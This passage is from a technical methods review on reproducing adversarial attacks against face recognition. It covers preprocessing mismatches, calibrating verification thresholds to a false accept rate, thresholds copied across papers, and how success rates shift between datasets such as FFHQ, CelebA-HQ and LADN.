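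That is plausible, but the test is weak because it involves only two detectors. Croft and colleagues found that MTCNN, RetinaFace and YOLO were almost interchangeable even without alignment, with success rates of at least 98% in every combination. Rates so close to 100% can hide a real change, though. For the momentum attack computed with MTCNN, the average similarity rose from −0.16 to 0.13 when RetinaFace supplied the boxes. This somewhat supports the idea that alignment absorbs the difference. A better test would align faces with landmarks from detectors whose boxes differ more, such as OpenCV and Centerface.

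The apparent disagreement about resizing is mostly a matter of wording. Croft and colleagues changed the formula for averaging neighbouring pixels but kept the region, scale and reading positions the same. In the other paper, "resampling" means changing all three. Both results can be true, and Parlayıcı and colleagues read them that way.

Bilinear resizes from different libraries may not be interchangeable, because libraries can sample an image at different positions. Croft and colleagues used PyTorch for all four methods, so their comparison does not cover this difference. In an extreme example from *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021), nearest-neighbour resizing turns an artificial 6 by 6 pixel image completely black in Pillow and completely white in OpenCV. Ordinary photographs change far less, but MI-FGSM's sensitivity to a quarter-pixel shift suggests that even a small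 difference in position could affect the success rate.

The papers also report different effects from running the detector on the attacked photograph. The resulting shift in the face's position weakened the attacks of Croft and colleagues but slightly helped those of Parlayıcı and colleagues. This is probably because one team computed its attacks on the crop and the other on the whole image. An attack tuned to one exact crop weakens when the crop moves, while one tuned to the whole image doesn't depend on an exact crop and benefits from the misplaced face.

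Both teams found that varying the preparation while computing the attack makes it more robust. Croft and colleagues mixed nine randomly chosen crops and resizes. For LowKey computed with MTCNN, this raised the success rate with OpenCV boxes from 66% to 90%. Parlayıcı and colleagues chose at random between whole-image resizing and alignment at each step. This raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 24.4% to 74.6% on aligned faces and from 54.8% to 68.2% on whole images.

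### Finding the step that differs

The most direct way to compare two front ends is to save the input tensor, the array of numbers each one passes to the network. In *ML-EXray*, Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021) developed a similar method to find out why networks lose accuracy on phones. Their tool records a pipeline's intermediate results, runs the same data through a trusted pipeline and compares the two step by step. They note that a wrong pixel range or channel order causes no error message, and that fixing such faults raised accuracy by up to 30% in their tests.

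For a face recognition attack, the procedure could be:

1. Choose about ten photographs, with both the unaltered and the attacked file for each.
2. Run them through the original code and save the tensor immediately before the network, as unrounded numbers. An ordinary image file would lose decimals and hide the pixel range.
3. Do the same in the rerun's code. Also save the decoded photograph, box, landmarks, crop and resized image from both.
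4. Feed the original tensors into the rerun's network. If the embeddings match the original ones, the network is the same and the difference lies in the front end.
5. Compare the saved results in order and find the first that differs. The tolerance should allow for rounding but stay well below one brightness level, which is 0.0078 on a scale from −1 to 1.
6. Starting from the original front end, replace one step at a time with the rerun's version. After each change, score all the photographs with a threshold calibrated for that combination.
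7. Repeat the replacements in the reverse order. If a step's effect changes a lot, report both values.

The comparison should begin with the decoded photograph because, as *SysNoise* (2023) found, even switching the software that decodes image files can lower a network's accuracy. At later steps, the pattern of differences often points to the cause:

| Difference between the tensors | Likely cause |
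|---|---|
| Disappears after swapping red and blue | Channel order |
| Disappears after multiplying and adding constants | Pixel range or normalisation |
| Appears along edges, with nothing displaced | Interpolation method or antialiasing |
| Everything is displaced by the same amount | Sampling positions or box |
| Displacement grows away from one point | Scale |

Measuring the distance between the eyes is a quick way to check for missing alignment. The standard template for 112-pixel faces places the eyes 35.24 pixels apart. Resizing a whole FFHQ photograph to that size should leave them about 27.5 pixels apart, given the 1.28 ratio.

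If it is unknown how the original photographs were prepared, a team can score the files as whole images, as crops to the detected face box and as aligned faces, and report all three success rates, since choosing the one closest to the published figure would be a guess. Shifting the images by half a pixel is also worth testing, because a large drop in the success rate shows that it depends on resizing details that papers rarely record.

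## Setting the verification threshold

The verification threshold that gives a false accept rate (FAR) of 1% depends on the recognizer, the front end and the photographs. Each evaluator therefore needs its own threshold, and stating the FAR alone is not enough to reproduce it.

### From impostor pairs to a threshold

Calibration takes five steps:

1. Collect photographs of many different people, none of whom appear in the attack test.
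2. Prepare each photograph with the evaluator's own front end and compute its embedding.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of different people.
4. Sort the similarities and place the threshold so that the chosen share of pairs lies above it.
5. Fix the threshold before scoring any attacked photographs, and record it together with the front end and the calibration photographs.

In symbols, if $s_1, \dots, s_N$ are the similarities of the impostor pairs, the false accept rate of a threshold $\tau$ is

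$$\mathrm{FAR}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[s_i > \tau]$$

For a FAR of 1%, the threshold is the 99th percentile of the impostor similarities.

Five people with one photograph each form ten impostor pairs. Suppose two front ends give these invented similarities:

| Front end | Similarities, highest first |
|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.24, 0.17, 0.12, 0.09, 0.07, 0.04, 0.02, 0.00, −0.03, −0.06 |
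| Whole image | 0.29, 0.23, 0.19, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10, 0.07, 0.05, 0.02, −0.01 |

For a FAR of 10%, one pair in ten should lie above the threshold. A threshold of 0.20 achieves this on the aligned faces. The same threshold accepts two pairs in ten on the whole images, so the FAR there is 20%, and the threshold would have to rise to about 0.25 to bring it down to 10%.

*On the Capacity of Distinguishable Synthetic Identity Generation under Face Verification* (Razeghi, 2026) defines a threshold as the output of a whole calibration protocol, which includes the sample, the preprocessing, the score convention and the selection rule. Some early attack papers had no such protocol. *Attacks on State-of-the-Art Face Recognition using Attentional Adversarial Attack Generative Network* (Song, Wu and Yang, 2018) counted an impersonation as successful above a cosine similarity of 0.45 and gave no FAR. It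 also averaged results over thresholds from 0 to 1, which avoids choosing one threshold but gives weight to many that no working system would use.

### How much data a threshold needs

Parlayıcı and colleagues calibrated on 500 FFHQ photographs, which form 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs. At a FAR of 1%, about 1,247 pairs lie above the threshold, but the pairs are not independent because each photograph appears in 499 of them. If one blurred face has an embedding unusually close to all the others, it raises 499 similarities.

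Fogliato and colleagues give the variance of a measured FAR when pairs share people. For $G$ people it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\widehat{\mathrm{FAR}}) = \frac{2}{G(G-1)}\,V + \frac{4(G-2)}{G(G-1)}\,C$$

With one photograph per person, $V$ is the variance of one pair's outcome (match or no match), and $C$ is the covariance between the outcomes of two pairs that share a person. If all pairs were independent, $C$ would be zero. With 500 people, the formula multiplies $V$ by 1/124,750 but $C$ by about 1/125, so even a small covariance can account for most of the uncertainty.

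A second calibration by Parlayıcı and colleagues, on 500 people from CelebA-HQ, shows this effect. At one threshold, MobileFace had a measured FAR of 8.87% on whole images, with a 95% interval from 7.37% to 10.21%. If the 124,750 pairs had been independent, the margin would have been only ±0.16 points. They estimate the FAR about as precisely as 1,500 independent pairs would. For IR152, the same calculation gives about 5,400.

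These intervals come from resampling people instead of pairs. A resample can include the same person twice, which pairs that person's photograph with itself at a similarity of 1. The code has to drop these false pairs, because with 500 people they add about 250 to the 1,247 pairs at the top of the list.

Setting a threshold for a very low FAR takes far more data. At 0.01%, only about 12 of the 124,750 pairs lie above the threshold, and several may involve the same photograph. At one in a million, the expected number is 0.12. Getting 1,000 pairs above that threshold would take a billion pairs, or about 45,000 people. *Breaking High Confidence* (2026) runs its main impersonation experiments at one in a million. On LFW and two other standard benchmarks, it reports accuracy at FARs of 1% and 0.1% and uses separately estimated thresholds for anything stricter. Bootstrap intervals are too narrow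 at such low rates, so Fogliato and colleagues recommend a Wilson interval with the variance above.

### The four constants copied since 2021

Ten of the thirteen surveyed attacks use the same four thresholds. Parlayıcı and colleagues traced these as far back as a file that the Adv-Makeup team committed on 25 July 2021. The file holds three values for each of four recognizers, which the program's printout labels as FARs of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Later papers use the values labelled 0.01. The same twelve values were added to AMT-GAN's code on 15 April 2022, and some later papers credit AMT-GAN with them. Adv-Makeup's scoring function also reappears under the same name in the code for TCA², three and a half years after Adv-Makeup.

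Parlayıcı and colleagues measured what these thresholds do on the 500 FFHQ photographs:

| Recognizer | Copied threshold | Threshold for 1%, aligned | Threshold for 1%, whole image | Actual FAR, aligned | Actual FAR, whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.202 | 1.41% | 2.32% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 1.82% | 3.67% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 2.04% | 2.38% |
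| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.79% | 5.36% |

The copied thresholds are meant to accept 1% of impostor pairs, but they accept 0.8% to 2.0% on aligned faces and 2.3% to 5.4% on whole images, where shared backgrounds and framing make strangers look more alike. The team concludes that the threshold table suits aligned faces, although most of these attacks are scored on other inputs. This conclusion fits MobileFace well but FaceNet poorly, because FaceNet's copied threshold is too low by a similar amount on aligned faces and whole images. Nobody has established which photographs the original calibration used, so part of the mismatch may come from the dataset.

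FFHQ has no identity labels, so some of its "impostor" pairs could show the same person. The CelebA-HQ calibration rules this out. On CelebA-HQ, the copied thresholds accept 0.5% to 2.0% of impostor pairs with aligned faces and 1.5% to 8.9% with whole images. The intervals for the two front ends overlap only for FaceNet.

All these FARs come from one team, but older published figures offer a partial check. Sun and colleagues' DiffAM paper lists how many unaltered CelebA-HQ photographs already match the person to be impersonated:

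| Recognizer | Unaltered photographs that match, DiffAM paper | Actual FAR on CelebA-HQ, whole image | Actual FAR on CelebA-HQ, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 3.80% | 4.49% | 1.97% |
| IRSE50 | 7.29% | 4.58% | 1.46% |
| FaceNet | 1.08% | 1.54% | 1.17% |
| MobileFace | 12.68% | 8.87% | 0.54% |

The published rates follow the whole-image column, with FaceNet lowest and MobileFace highest. On aligned faces, MobileFace is the lowest of the four. A badly fitting threshold is therefore probably a large part of why unaltered photographs so often "succeed" at impersonation. The choice of faces may also contribute, since the test had only four target identities.

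Calibrating a threshold properly but with the wrong preprocessing causes the same problem. Parlayıcı and colleagues set thresholds for three newer recognizers on aligned faces, then applied them to images prepared in other ways. The actual FAR stayed between 0.97% and 1.11% with other versions of alignment, but it was 1.3% to 2.7% on whole images and 2.6% to 8.9% on faces cropped to the detector's box. Three of the attacks that use the copied table are scored on box crops.

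DiffPrivate uses its own thresholds, which may instead be too strict. Its threshold for IR152 is 0.42, more than twice the threshold for either front end in the FFHQ calibration. If DiffPrivate uses the same IR152 network as the calibration, it accepts far fewer than 1% of strangers, which makes dodging look easier than it should.

### Opposite errors in dodging and impersonation

A threshold that is too low understates the success rate of dodging and overstates that of impersonation, as the earlier example with five similarity scores showed. The copied MobileFace threshold has this effect on whole images. A similarity of 0.35 is above the copied threshold of 0.302 but below the calibrated threshold of 0.402, so recalibrating turns a failed dodge into a success and a successful impersonation into a failure.

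Parlayıcı and colleagues rescored their runs of AMT-GAN and DiffAM on whole images with calibrated thresholds, without changing any of the images. The impersonation success rate fell from 30.2% to 14.1% for AMT-GAN and from 31.6% to 14.7% for DiffAM.

The threshold also changes the apparent cost of alignment, which is the success rate on aligned faces minus the rate on whole images. In percentage points:

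| Attack | Task | Copied thresholds | Calibrated thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Dodging | −19.3 | −30.5 |
| The team's own attack | Dodging | −3.2 | −6.9 |
| AMT-GAN | Impersonation | −12.8 | −1.3 |
| DiffAM | Impersonation | −5.7 | +8.1 |

AMT-GAN's remaining loss of 1.3 points can't be distinguished from zero.

The sizes of these changes are more informative than their direction, which the team treats as a prediction that its data confirmed. The direction follows almost entirely from arithmetic, because raising a threshold can never lower a dodging rate or raise an impersonation rate, and calibration raises the whole-image thresholds more than the aligned ones.

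Correcting AMT-GAN's published rate requires the similarity scores from the original run. Halving the published rate would not correct it, because the 30.2% comes from a rerun whose rate was already below the published one. Someone trying to reproduce a published rate should first use the original threshold, even if it is wrong, and then report the rate at a calibrated threshold in a separate column.

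### Carrying a threshold to other photographs

The threshold needed for a given FAR can also change when only the photographs change. In *OneFace*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022) calibrated one recognizer separately on four groups of faces in the RFW dataset. For a FAR of 0.01%, the threshold was 0.384 for the group labelled Caucasian, 0.403 for Asian, 0.419 for Indian and 0.455 for African. They then set a single threshold for the whole dataset at the same overall FAR. The actual rate was about 0.009% for Caucasian faces and 0.093% for African faces, a tenfold difference.

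One objection to the usual practice of recalibrating on every test set is that a deployed system applies the same threshold to every photograph. In a reproduction, recalibrating is useful for comparing attacks at equal FARs, while a fixed threshold is useful for showing how one particular system would behave. A report that uses a fixed threshold should also state the actual FAR on the new photographs.

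Apila (2026), in *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition*, measured how badly a carried threshold can miss. The study concerns European border control, where privacy law makes real calibration photographs hard to obtain. It uses a small recognizer called EdgeFace and two sets of computer-generated faces, which give quite different thresholds for the same target:

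| Calibration set | Target FAR 0.1% | Target FAR 0.05% | Target FAR 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUXSyn-ID | 0.492 | 0.518 | 0.630 |
| Syn-Multi-PIE | 0.640 | 0.663 | 0.725 |

Apila then applied each threshold to other datasets, including two of real people, Color FERET (controlled frontal portraits) and CFPW (everyday pictures). False rejections are same-person pairs that the threshold rejects.

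| Calibrated on | Applied to | Actual FAR at target 0.1% | False rejections at target 0.1% | False rejections at target 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUXSyn-ID | Syn-Multi-PIE | 2.390% | 0.073% | 3.687% |
| Syn-Multi-PIE | FLUXSyn-ID | 0.0006% | 0.208% | 13.96% |
| FLUXSyn-ID | Color FERET | 0.0007% | 0.000% | 0.219% |
| Syn-Multi-PIE | Color FERET | 0.0002% | 0.329% | 5.942% |
| Syn-Multi-PIE | CFPW | Below 0.0002% | 28.47% | 67.62% |

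The actual FAR is 24 times the target in the first row and less than a hundredth of the target in the second. This is probably because the generated faces of different people resemble one another more than real ones do. The average similarity between different people is 0.199 in Syn-Multi-PIE and 0.107 in FLUXSyn-ID, but 0.015 in both real datasets. Thresholds calibrated on generated faces are therefore too strict for real faces.

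The setting in the last row would badly distort a dodging test that compares different photographs of one person, because 28% of unaltered pairs would count as dodged. Some of those rejections may come from difficult photographs, since the study's tables do not include thresholds calibrated on CFPW.

Apila also provides independent evidence that calibration can change an attack's success rate. The study tested 2,175 morphs, each a blend of two people's faces, and counted how often the recognizer accepted a morph as the person it resembled less. With the same images and recognizer, at a nominal FAR of 0.1%, this happened for 73.4% of morphs with the FLUXSyn-ID threshold and 13.6% with the Syn-Multi-PIE threshold.

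Two other recent papers also show that error rates can change greatly when a threshold is reused on different data. *Doctor Trigger* (2026) describes a face-verification defence that should reject only a set share of genuine faces. When thresholds were carried between three datasets, the actual share ranged from none observed to about 125 times the target. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) keeps a threshold of 0.495 while image quality falls. On the worst images, the system recognizes at most 1.7% of people who are in its gallery. In a dodging test, these failures would look like successful attacks.

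Researchers still commonly set a threshold on one dataset and apply it to another. In *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, Rosberg, Englund and colleagues (2026) set their thresholds on pairs from VGGFace2 and apply them to FaceForensics++. But they name the calibration set and print every threshold, so another team can check the actual FARs.

### Comparing with several photographs of one person

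When a match with any of a person's photographs counts as recognition, a stranger has several chances to match. If each comparison wrongly accepts 1% of strangers and the comparisons are independent, then $1 - 0.99^9$, or 8.6%, of strangers will match at least one of nine photographs. Photographs of one person resemble each other, so the real figure should be lower, but it will still exceed 1%.

The threshold must therefore rise with the number of photographs. Parlayıcı and colleagues calibrated it for IR152 on whole images with one photograph each of 500 people, comparing each photograph with 20 random sets drawn from the other people. To keep the FAR at 1%, they needed these thresholds:

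| Matching rule | 1 photograph | 4 photographs | 9 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any photograph matches | 0.228 | 0.296 | 0.322 |
| Average similarity | 0.228 | 0.133 | 0.103 |

The threshold is lower under the averaging rule because a stranger may resemble one photograph by chance but is unlikely to resemble all nine. Using 0.228 for every case would let in too many strangers under the first rule, which understates dodging, and too few under the averaging rule, which overstates it. Each calibration set mixed several people, whose photographs differ more than one person's do, so a real set of four or nine photographs would probably need a somewhat lower threshold under the first rule and a higher one under the averaging rule.

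### The paired cosine shift

When a team wants to know only how a change of front end affects an attack, it can avoid thresholds altogether. Parlayıcı and colleagues start from the margin by which a dodging attack succeeds. For front end $P$ with threshold $\tau_P$, let $c_P$ be the similarity between the attacked photograph and its own original:

$$m_P = \tau_P - c_P$$

The margin is positive when the attack succeeds. Moving from whole images to aligned faces changes it by

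$$m_{\mathrm{aligned}} - m_{\mathrm{whole}} = (\tau_{\mathrm{aligned}} - \tau_{\mathrm{whole}}) - (c_{\mathrm{aligned}} - c_{\mathrm{whole}})$$

An unaltered photograph has a similarity of 1 with itself on both front ends, so its margin changes by exactly $\tau_{\mathrm{aligned}} - \tau_{\mathrm{whole}}$. That part has nothing to do with the attack. Subtracting it leaves the paired cosine shift:

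$$\Delta\cos = c_{\mathrm{whole}} - c_{\mathrm{aligned}}$$

For example, the IR152 thresholds are 0.202 for whole images and 0.179 for aligned faces. If an attacked photograph has similarities of 0.15 and 0.25 respectively, its margin falls from 0.052 to −0.071, a change of −0.123. The difference in thresholds accounts for −0.023 of that change, and the difference in similarities (0.15 − 0.25) accounts for the remaining −0.100. A negative shift means that the face is easier to recognize after alignment, so the whole-image test overstated the protection.

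The cancellation works only when the reference is the photograph's own original, because an unaltered photograph does not have a similarity of 1 with another picture of the same person or with an impersonation target. For those references, a team would also have to measure how the unaltered photograph's similarity changes between the front ends and subtract that change.

### Why differences in success rate shrink near 0% and 100%

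In the earlier MI-FGSM test at six perturbation budgets, Parlayıcı and colleagues also measured the effect of alignment, both as a change in success rate and as a cosine shift:

| Budget (out of 255) | 8 | 12 | 16 | 21 | 26 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging rate, whole image | 3.2% | 25.2% | 59.6% | 84.5% | 93.2% | 96.3% |
| Change with alignment (points) | −2.7 | −11.0 | −22.2 | −20.1 | −10.7 | −5.2 |
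| Paired cosine shift | −0.030 | −0.037 | −0.037 | −0.034 | −0.032 | −0.028 |

The largest change in the dodging rate is 8.2 times the smallest, while the largest cosine shift is only 1.34 times the smallest. If alignment raises every similarity by 0.04 relative to the threshold, the outcome changes only for photographs that were less than 0.04 below it. At a budget of 8, few photographs are below the threshold. At 32, most are so far below it that a rise of 0.04 makes no difference. At 16, many are just below it, so the success rate drops sharply.

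A small difference in success rate near 0% or 100% is therefore weak evidence that two front ends are equivalent. The same effect explains why alignment lowered the success rate of the team's own attack less at a FAR of 1% than at 10% in the tests where a match with any of several photographs counted. At 1%, the rate fell by only 4.0 points, because it was already 100% on whole images. At 10%, which lowers the threshold and makes dodging harder, it fell by 11.1 points.

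### What the shift cannot say about risk

The cosine shift measures the effect of the front end but not the risk that someone relying on the attack will still be recognized. The shift is almost the same at budgets of 8 and 26 (−0.030 and −0.032), but the dodging rate after alignment is about 0.5% at the smaller budget and 82.5% at the larger. Estimating the risk requires a threshold, a FAR and photographs like those the system will receive.

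Shifts on different recognizers are not directly comparable either. Impostor-pair similarities have a standard deviation of about 0.16 on FaceNet but 0.06 on one of the newer recognizers, so a shift of 0.1 is much larger relative to the spread on the newer one. Averages can also hide opposite effects. For the team's own attack on FFHQ, the average shift over four recognizers is only −0.013, because a shift of +0.136 on MobileFace mostly offsets the average shift of −0.063 on the other three.

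## Moving the attack to a new dataset

A team can match the attack code, the front end and the calibration procedure and still get a different success rate on new photographs. The clearest example comes from Parlayıcı and colleagues, who scored MI-FGSM dodging images from three datasets on three recognizers that had played no part in computing the attack. They resized whole photographs and set a separate threshold for each dataset at a false accept rate of 1%. The table gives the dodging rates, with the thresholds in brackets:

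| Recognizer | FFHQ | CelebA-HQ | LADN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 31.1% (0.155) | 54.3% (0.177) | 87.0% (0.221) |
| MobileFaceNet | 58.9% (0.231) | 86.5% (0.307) | 96.7% (0.318) |
| ResNet-100 | 32.6% (0.181) | 49.8% (0.192) | 88.5% (0.240) |

On ResNet-50, the rate almost triples between FFHQ and LADN.

### How much of the spread the photographs explain

The perturbation budget was 16/255 on all three datasets, so it cannot explain the spread in success rates. Sampling error is too small to explain it. The FFHQ rates come from 1,000 photographs and the others from 150 each, with four attacked versions of every photograph. If each photograph is counted only once, the margins of error on ResNet-50 are 2.9 points for FFHQ, 8.0 for CelebA-HQ and 5.4 for LADN, while the gaps between neighbouring datasets are 23 and 33 points. The FFHQ images were also attacked with the FaceNet normalisation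 fault described earlier, but a set of 300 photographs attacked without it scored 35.4%, about 4 points higher.

A more serious complication is that the thresholds rise from FFHQ to LADN, which makes dodging easier. They rise because the recognizer gives pairs of different people higher similarity scores in LADN. On ResNet-50, the threshold rises by 0.066, slightly more than one standard deviation of the FFHQ impostor similarities.

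Another of the team's experiments gives a rough idea of how much such a rise can increase the dodging rate. They scored one set of CelebA-HQ images on the four older recognizers at three false accept rates. The dodging rate was 43.5% at a false accept rate of 10%, 52.3% at 5% and 74.7% at 1%. If impostor similarities follow a bell curve, going from 10% to 1% also raises the threshold by about one standard deviation. The threshold alone could therefore account for roughly 30 of the 56 points between FFHQ and LADN. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the recognizers and photographs were different.

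The ResNet-100 results are better evidence that the photographs matter too. The model's threshold is only 0.011 higher on CelebA-HQ than on FFHQ, about a sixth of a standard deviation, yet its dodging rate is 17 points higher, with a margin of error of about 8.5 points. Most of that difference probably comes from the photographs. The datasets differ in several ways, so these results don't identify which property of the photographs is responsible.

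### What changes with the photographs

Most of the directions in this table follow from how scoring works. Few of them have direct measurements on face recognition attacks.

| Property | How it can raise success | How it can lower success |
|---|---|---|
| Face size and framing | A larger face receives more of a perturbation spread over the whole picture | Alignment enlarges a small face, which weakens some attacks |
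| Resolution and compression | Blurred faces give the recognizer less detail to match | Shrinking or compressing attacked files removes fine changes |
| Pose | A side view matches the person's other photographs less well, which helps dodging | A side view starts further from a frontal target, which hinders impersonation |
| Identities paired | Some strangers already look alike to the recognizer | Some faces resist attacks that transfer well on others |
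| Demographic mix | Impersonation starts closer within one demographic group | Impersonation starts further away across groups |
| Generator's training photographs | Test photographs that resemble them suit the generator | The generator may handle unfamiliar faces badly |

Resolution matters because the budget applies to each pixel. Parlayıcı and colleagues shrank their photographs to 256 pixels a side before attacking them. If another team attacks the full 1,024-pixel CelebA-HQ files instead, a simple bilinear resize to 112 pixels reads only about 5% of the pixels, compared with 77% at 256. An attack computed through that resize can change only the pixels it reads, so a different resize would remove most of the attack's effect.

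Heavy compression of the photographs before the attack removes facial detail but doesn't affect the perturbation, which the attack adds later. Compression after the attack can weaken the perturbation itself. In the compression test described earlier, saving the attacked files as JPEG weakened MI-FGSM but barely changed the success rate of the team's own, smoother attack, which was 93.2% at quality 100 and 92.9% at quality 50. A team whose new dataset comes as JPEG files should check that its code does not also save the attacked images as JPEG.

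Pose matters more in a dodging test when the reference is another photograph than when each photograph is compared with its own original, because similarity to the original starts at 1 from any angle. Yang and colleagues tested attacks on LFW and on CFP-FP, which pairs frontal views with profiles, and applied the same alignment and 112-pixel crop to both. Using the same preparation prevents a difference in preparation from being mistaken for an effect of pose.

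Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) found in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* that faces sharing an attribute such as gender or race lie close together in a recognizer's embedding space. Two strangers from the same group therefore tend to start closer to the threshold than two from different groups, which makes impersonation easier. If a team recalibrates on a dataset with little demographic variety, the threshold will probably rise, which offsets some of that advantage and makes dodging easier.

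Kim and colleagues also report that some photographs consistently fail in transfer attacks, both with their own method and with a classical iterative one. A dataset with more such faces would give a lower success rate. The choice of target identities has a similar effect but is easier to control. An impersonation test with four fixed targets can keep those four when the other photographs change, whereas a test on random pairs replaces both photographs in each pair.

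A generative attack depends on the data used to train its generator. The published averages for DiffAM imply a success rate of about 80.0% on LADN, against 75.79% on CelebA-HQ, even though the release loads a diffusion model trained on CelebA-HQ. If the LADN runs used the same model, any advantage from training on CelebA-HQ was too small to outweigh the other differences between the datasets. A direct test would be to retrain the generator on the new photographs and change nothing else. Checking that no test photograph was in the original training set would also help, since an overlap could inflate the old rate.

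### The framing test

The three datasets also frame faces differently, so comparing them partly tests why alignment weakens attacks. Parlayıcı and colleagues measured how many times larger a face is in an aligned crop than after a whole-image resize. This scale mismatch is 1.28 for FFHQ, 1.31 for CelebA-HQ and 1.10 for LADN. After a whole-image resize, the eyes are therefore about 32 pixels apart in LADN and about 27 in the other two.

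The team's own attack is mostly smooth, and their earlier tests had shown that such an attack weakens when the face changes size. It should therefore lose little on LADN, where alignment barely enlarges the face. MI-FGSM depends on exactly which positions the resize reads. Alignment changes those positions however large the face is, so MI-FGSM should lose about as much on every dataset. The paired cosine shifts, averaged over IR152, IRSE50 and FaceNet, fit both predictions:

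| Dataset | Scale mismatch | Team's own attack | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ | 1.28 | −0.063 | −0.134 |
| CelebA-HQ | 1.31 | −0.075 | −0.126 |
| LADN | 1.10 | −0.011 | −0.112 |

The largest loss of protection is almost seven times the smallest for the team's own attack, but only 1.2 times for MI-FGSM.

The averages leave out MobileFace, whose shift had the opposite sign in five of the six combinations of attack and dataset. With MobileFace included, the averages for the team's own attack are −0.013 on FFHQ, −0.002 on CelebA-HQ and +0.053 on LADN. LADN still shows no loss, but FFHQ now loses more than CelebA-HQ despite its slightly smaller mismatch. That reversal means little because the two mismatches, 1.28 and 1.31, are nearly the same. In effect, the test compares two framings, and the dataset with the closer framing also differs in pose and in the people it shows. The earlier experiment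 that varied face size alone is stronger evidence for the scale explanation.

Framing also can't fully explain why MI-FGSM does so well on LADN. Alignment gives every face the same size, yet the dodging rate on ResNet-50 still rises from 0.6% on FFHQ to 2.0% on CelebA-HQ and 16.2% on LADN. The aligned thresholds rise too, from 0.146 to 0.165 and 0.186, so the threshold is again part of the difference.

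### LFW against CelebA-HQ

Two papers report impersonation rates for the same attacks on LFW and CelebA-HQ. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition with Beneficial Perturbation*, drew 1,000 random pairs of strangers from each dataset. Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition with Diverse Parameters*, reused the same selections and compared nine attacks with a budget of 10/255 and 200 steps. Four of them, computed on IR152, gave these success rates, with LFW first and CelebA-HQ second:

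| Attack | Against IRSE50 | Against FaceNet | Against MobileFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIM, a basic gradient attack | 29.0% → 39.2% | 9.3% → 14.1% | 5.6% → 12.6% |
| DI, which varies the image at random | 46.9% → 57.6% | 21.7% → 27.6% | 14.4% → 27.0% |
| SIA, which varies parts of the image | 52.6% → 60.8% | 26.3% → 26.9% | 19.6% → 30.4% |
| DPA, the team's own attack | 99.4% → 98.0% | 90.3% → 82.4% | 96.4% → 95.1% |

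The other five attacks in this comparison also scored higher on CelebA-HQ against all three recognizers. Across all four choices of surrogate, the eight older attacks scored higher on CelebA-HQ in 72 of 96 comparisons, while DPA scored lower in 11 of 12. Many of the individual differences are within sampling error. The comparisons also share photographs, so the 96 amount to far fewer independent results.

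The team used the same attack settings and thresholds on both datasets. The thresholds came from the whole of LFW, at a false accept rate of 0.1%, but they could give a quite different false accept rate on CelebA-HQ. If the LFW threshold is too low for CelebA-HQ, impersonation gets easier without any change in the attack.

However, a badly fitting threshold would either raise or lower the success rates of all attacks against a given recognizer. Against FaceNet, FIM's success rate rose by about 5 points and DPA's fell by about 8, with the same threshold and pairs. The photographs must therefore affect the two attacks differently.

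One possible explanation is that images of different people start out more similar in CelebA-HQ, but attacks raise their similarity less. Suppose the average starting similarity is 0.05 on LFW and 0.08 on CelebA-HQ, and every attack adds 10% less similarity on CelebA-HQ. A weak attack that adds 0.10 on LFW reaches 0.15 there and 0.17 on CelebA-HQ. A strong attack that adds 0.40 on LFW reaches 0.45 there but only 0.44 on CelebA-HQ. Neither paper reports the similarities needed to check this.

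The choice of surrogate can also determine whether the success rate rises or falls on the new dataset. In the 2022 paper, MI-FGSM's success rate against IRSE50 rose from 27.1% on LFW to 36.0% on CelebA-HQ when IR152 was the surrogate, but fell from 74.0% to 65.2% when MobileFace was. Two rows of eight figures in that paper's tables are identical for the two datasets, which suggests copying errors. However, the 2024 paper reports the same reversal for FIM, whose success rate rose by 10.2 points with IR152 as the surrogate and fell by 4.4 points with MobileFace. The two papers share authors and photographs, so neither is independent confirmation of the other.

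### Ruling out error before blaming the photographs

A lower rate on a new dataset could still come from a fault, such as code that misreads a new file format, rather than from a real difference between the datasets. Work on ordinary image classifiers offers a precedent for telling these apart. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested existing classifiers on a new ImageNet test set, built by following the original collection procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower than on the original test set, but the classifiers ranked in much the same order.

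Running both sets matters because a classifier that still reaches its usual accuracy on the old images is probably working properly. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they chose images that more human annotators had labelled the same way, most of the drop disappeared. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later traced much of the drop to noise in the measure of annotator agreement used to select the images, and estimated that only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. One selection step had changed the dataset's difficulty, even though the replication was careful.

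Before moving an attack to a new dataset, a face recognition team can run two checks on the old one. It first reruns the attack on the original sample of photographs. It then draws a fresh sample from the same dataset by the original rules and runs the attack on that. Drawing a fresh sample is easy with CelebA-HQ because most papers use only 1,000 of its 30,000 photographs. If the success rate holds on the original sample but drops on the fresh one, the original sample was unusually favourable or the attack had been tuned to it. If the rate holds on both samples and changes only on the new dataset, the likely cause is the new photographs or the way the code reads them.

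### Separating the photographs from the threshold

Next, the team scores the old and new datasets twice each, once with the old threshold and once with a threshold calibrated on that dataset's impostor pairs. The attack settings, front end and recognizers stay the same. The team needs to run the attack only once per dataset, because it can apply any threshold to the saved similarities.

Suppose a paper reports a dodging rate of 48% at a threshold of 0.24. A second team reproduces that rate and then moves to a new dataset, with these invented results:

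| Photographs | Threshold | Actual false accept rate | Dodging rate |
|---|---|---|---|
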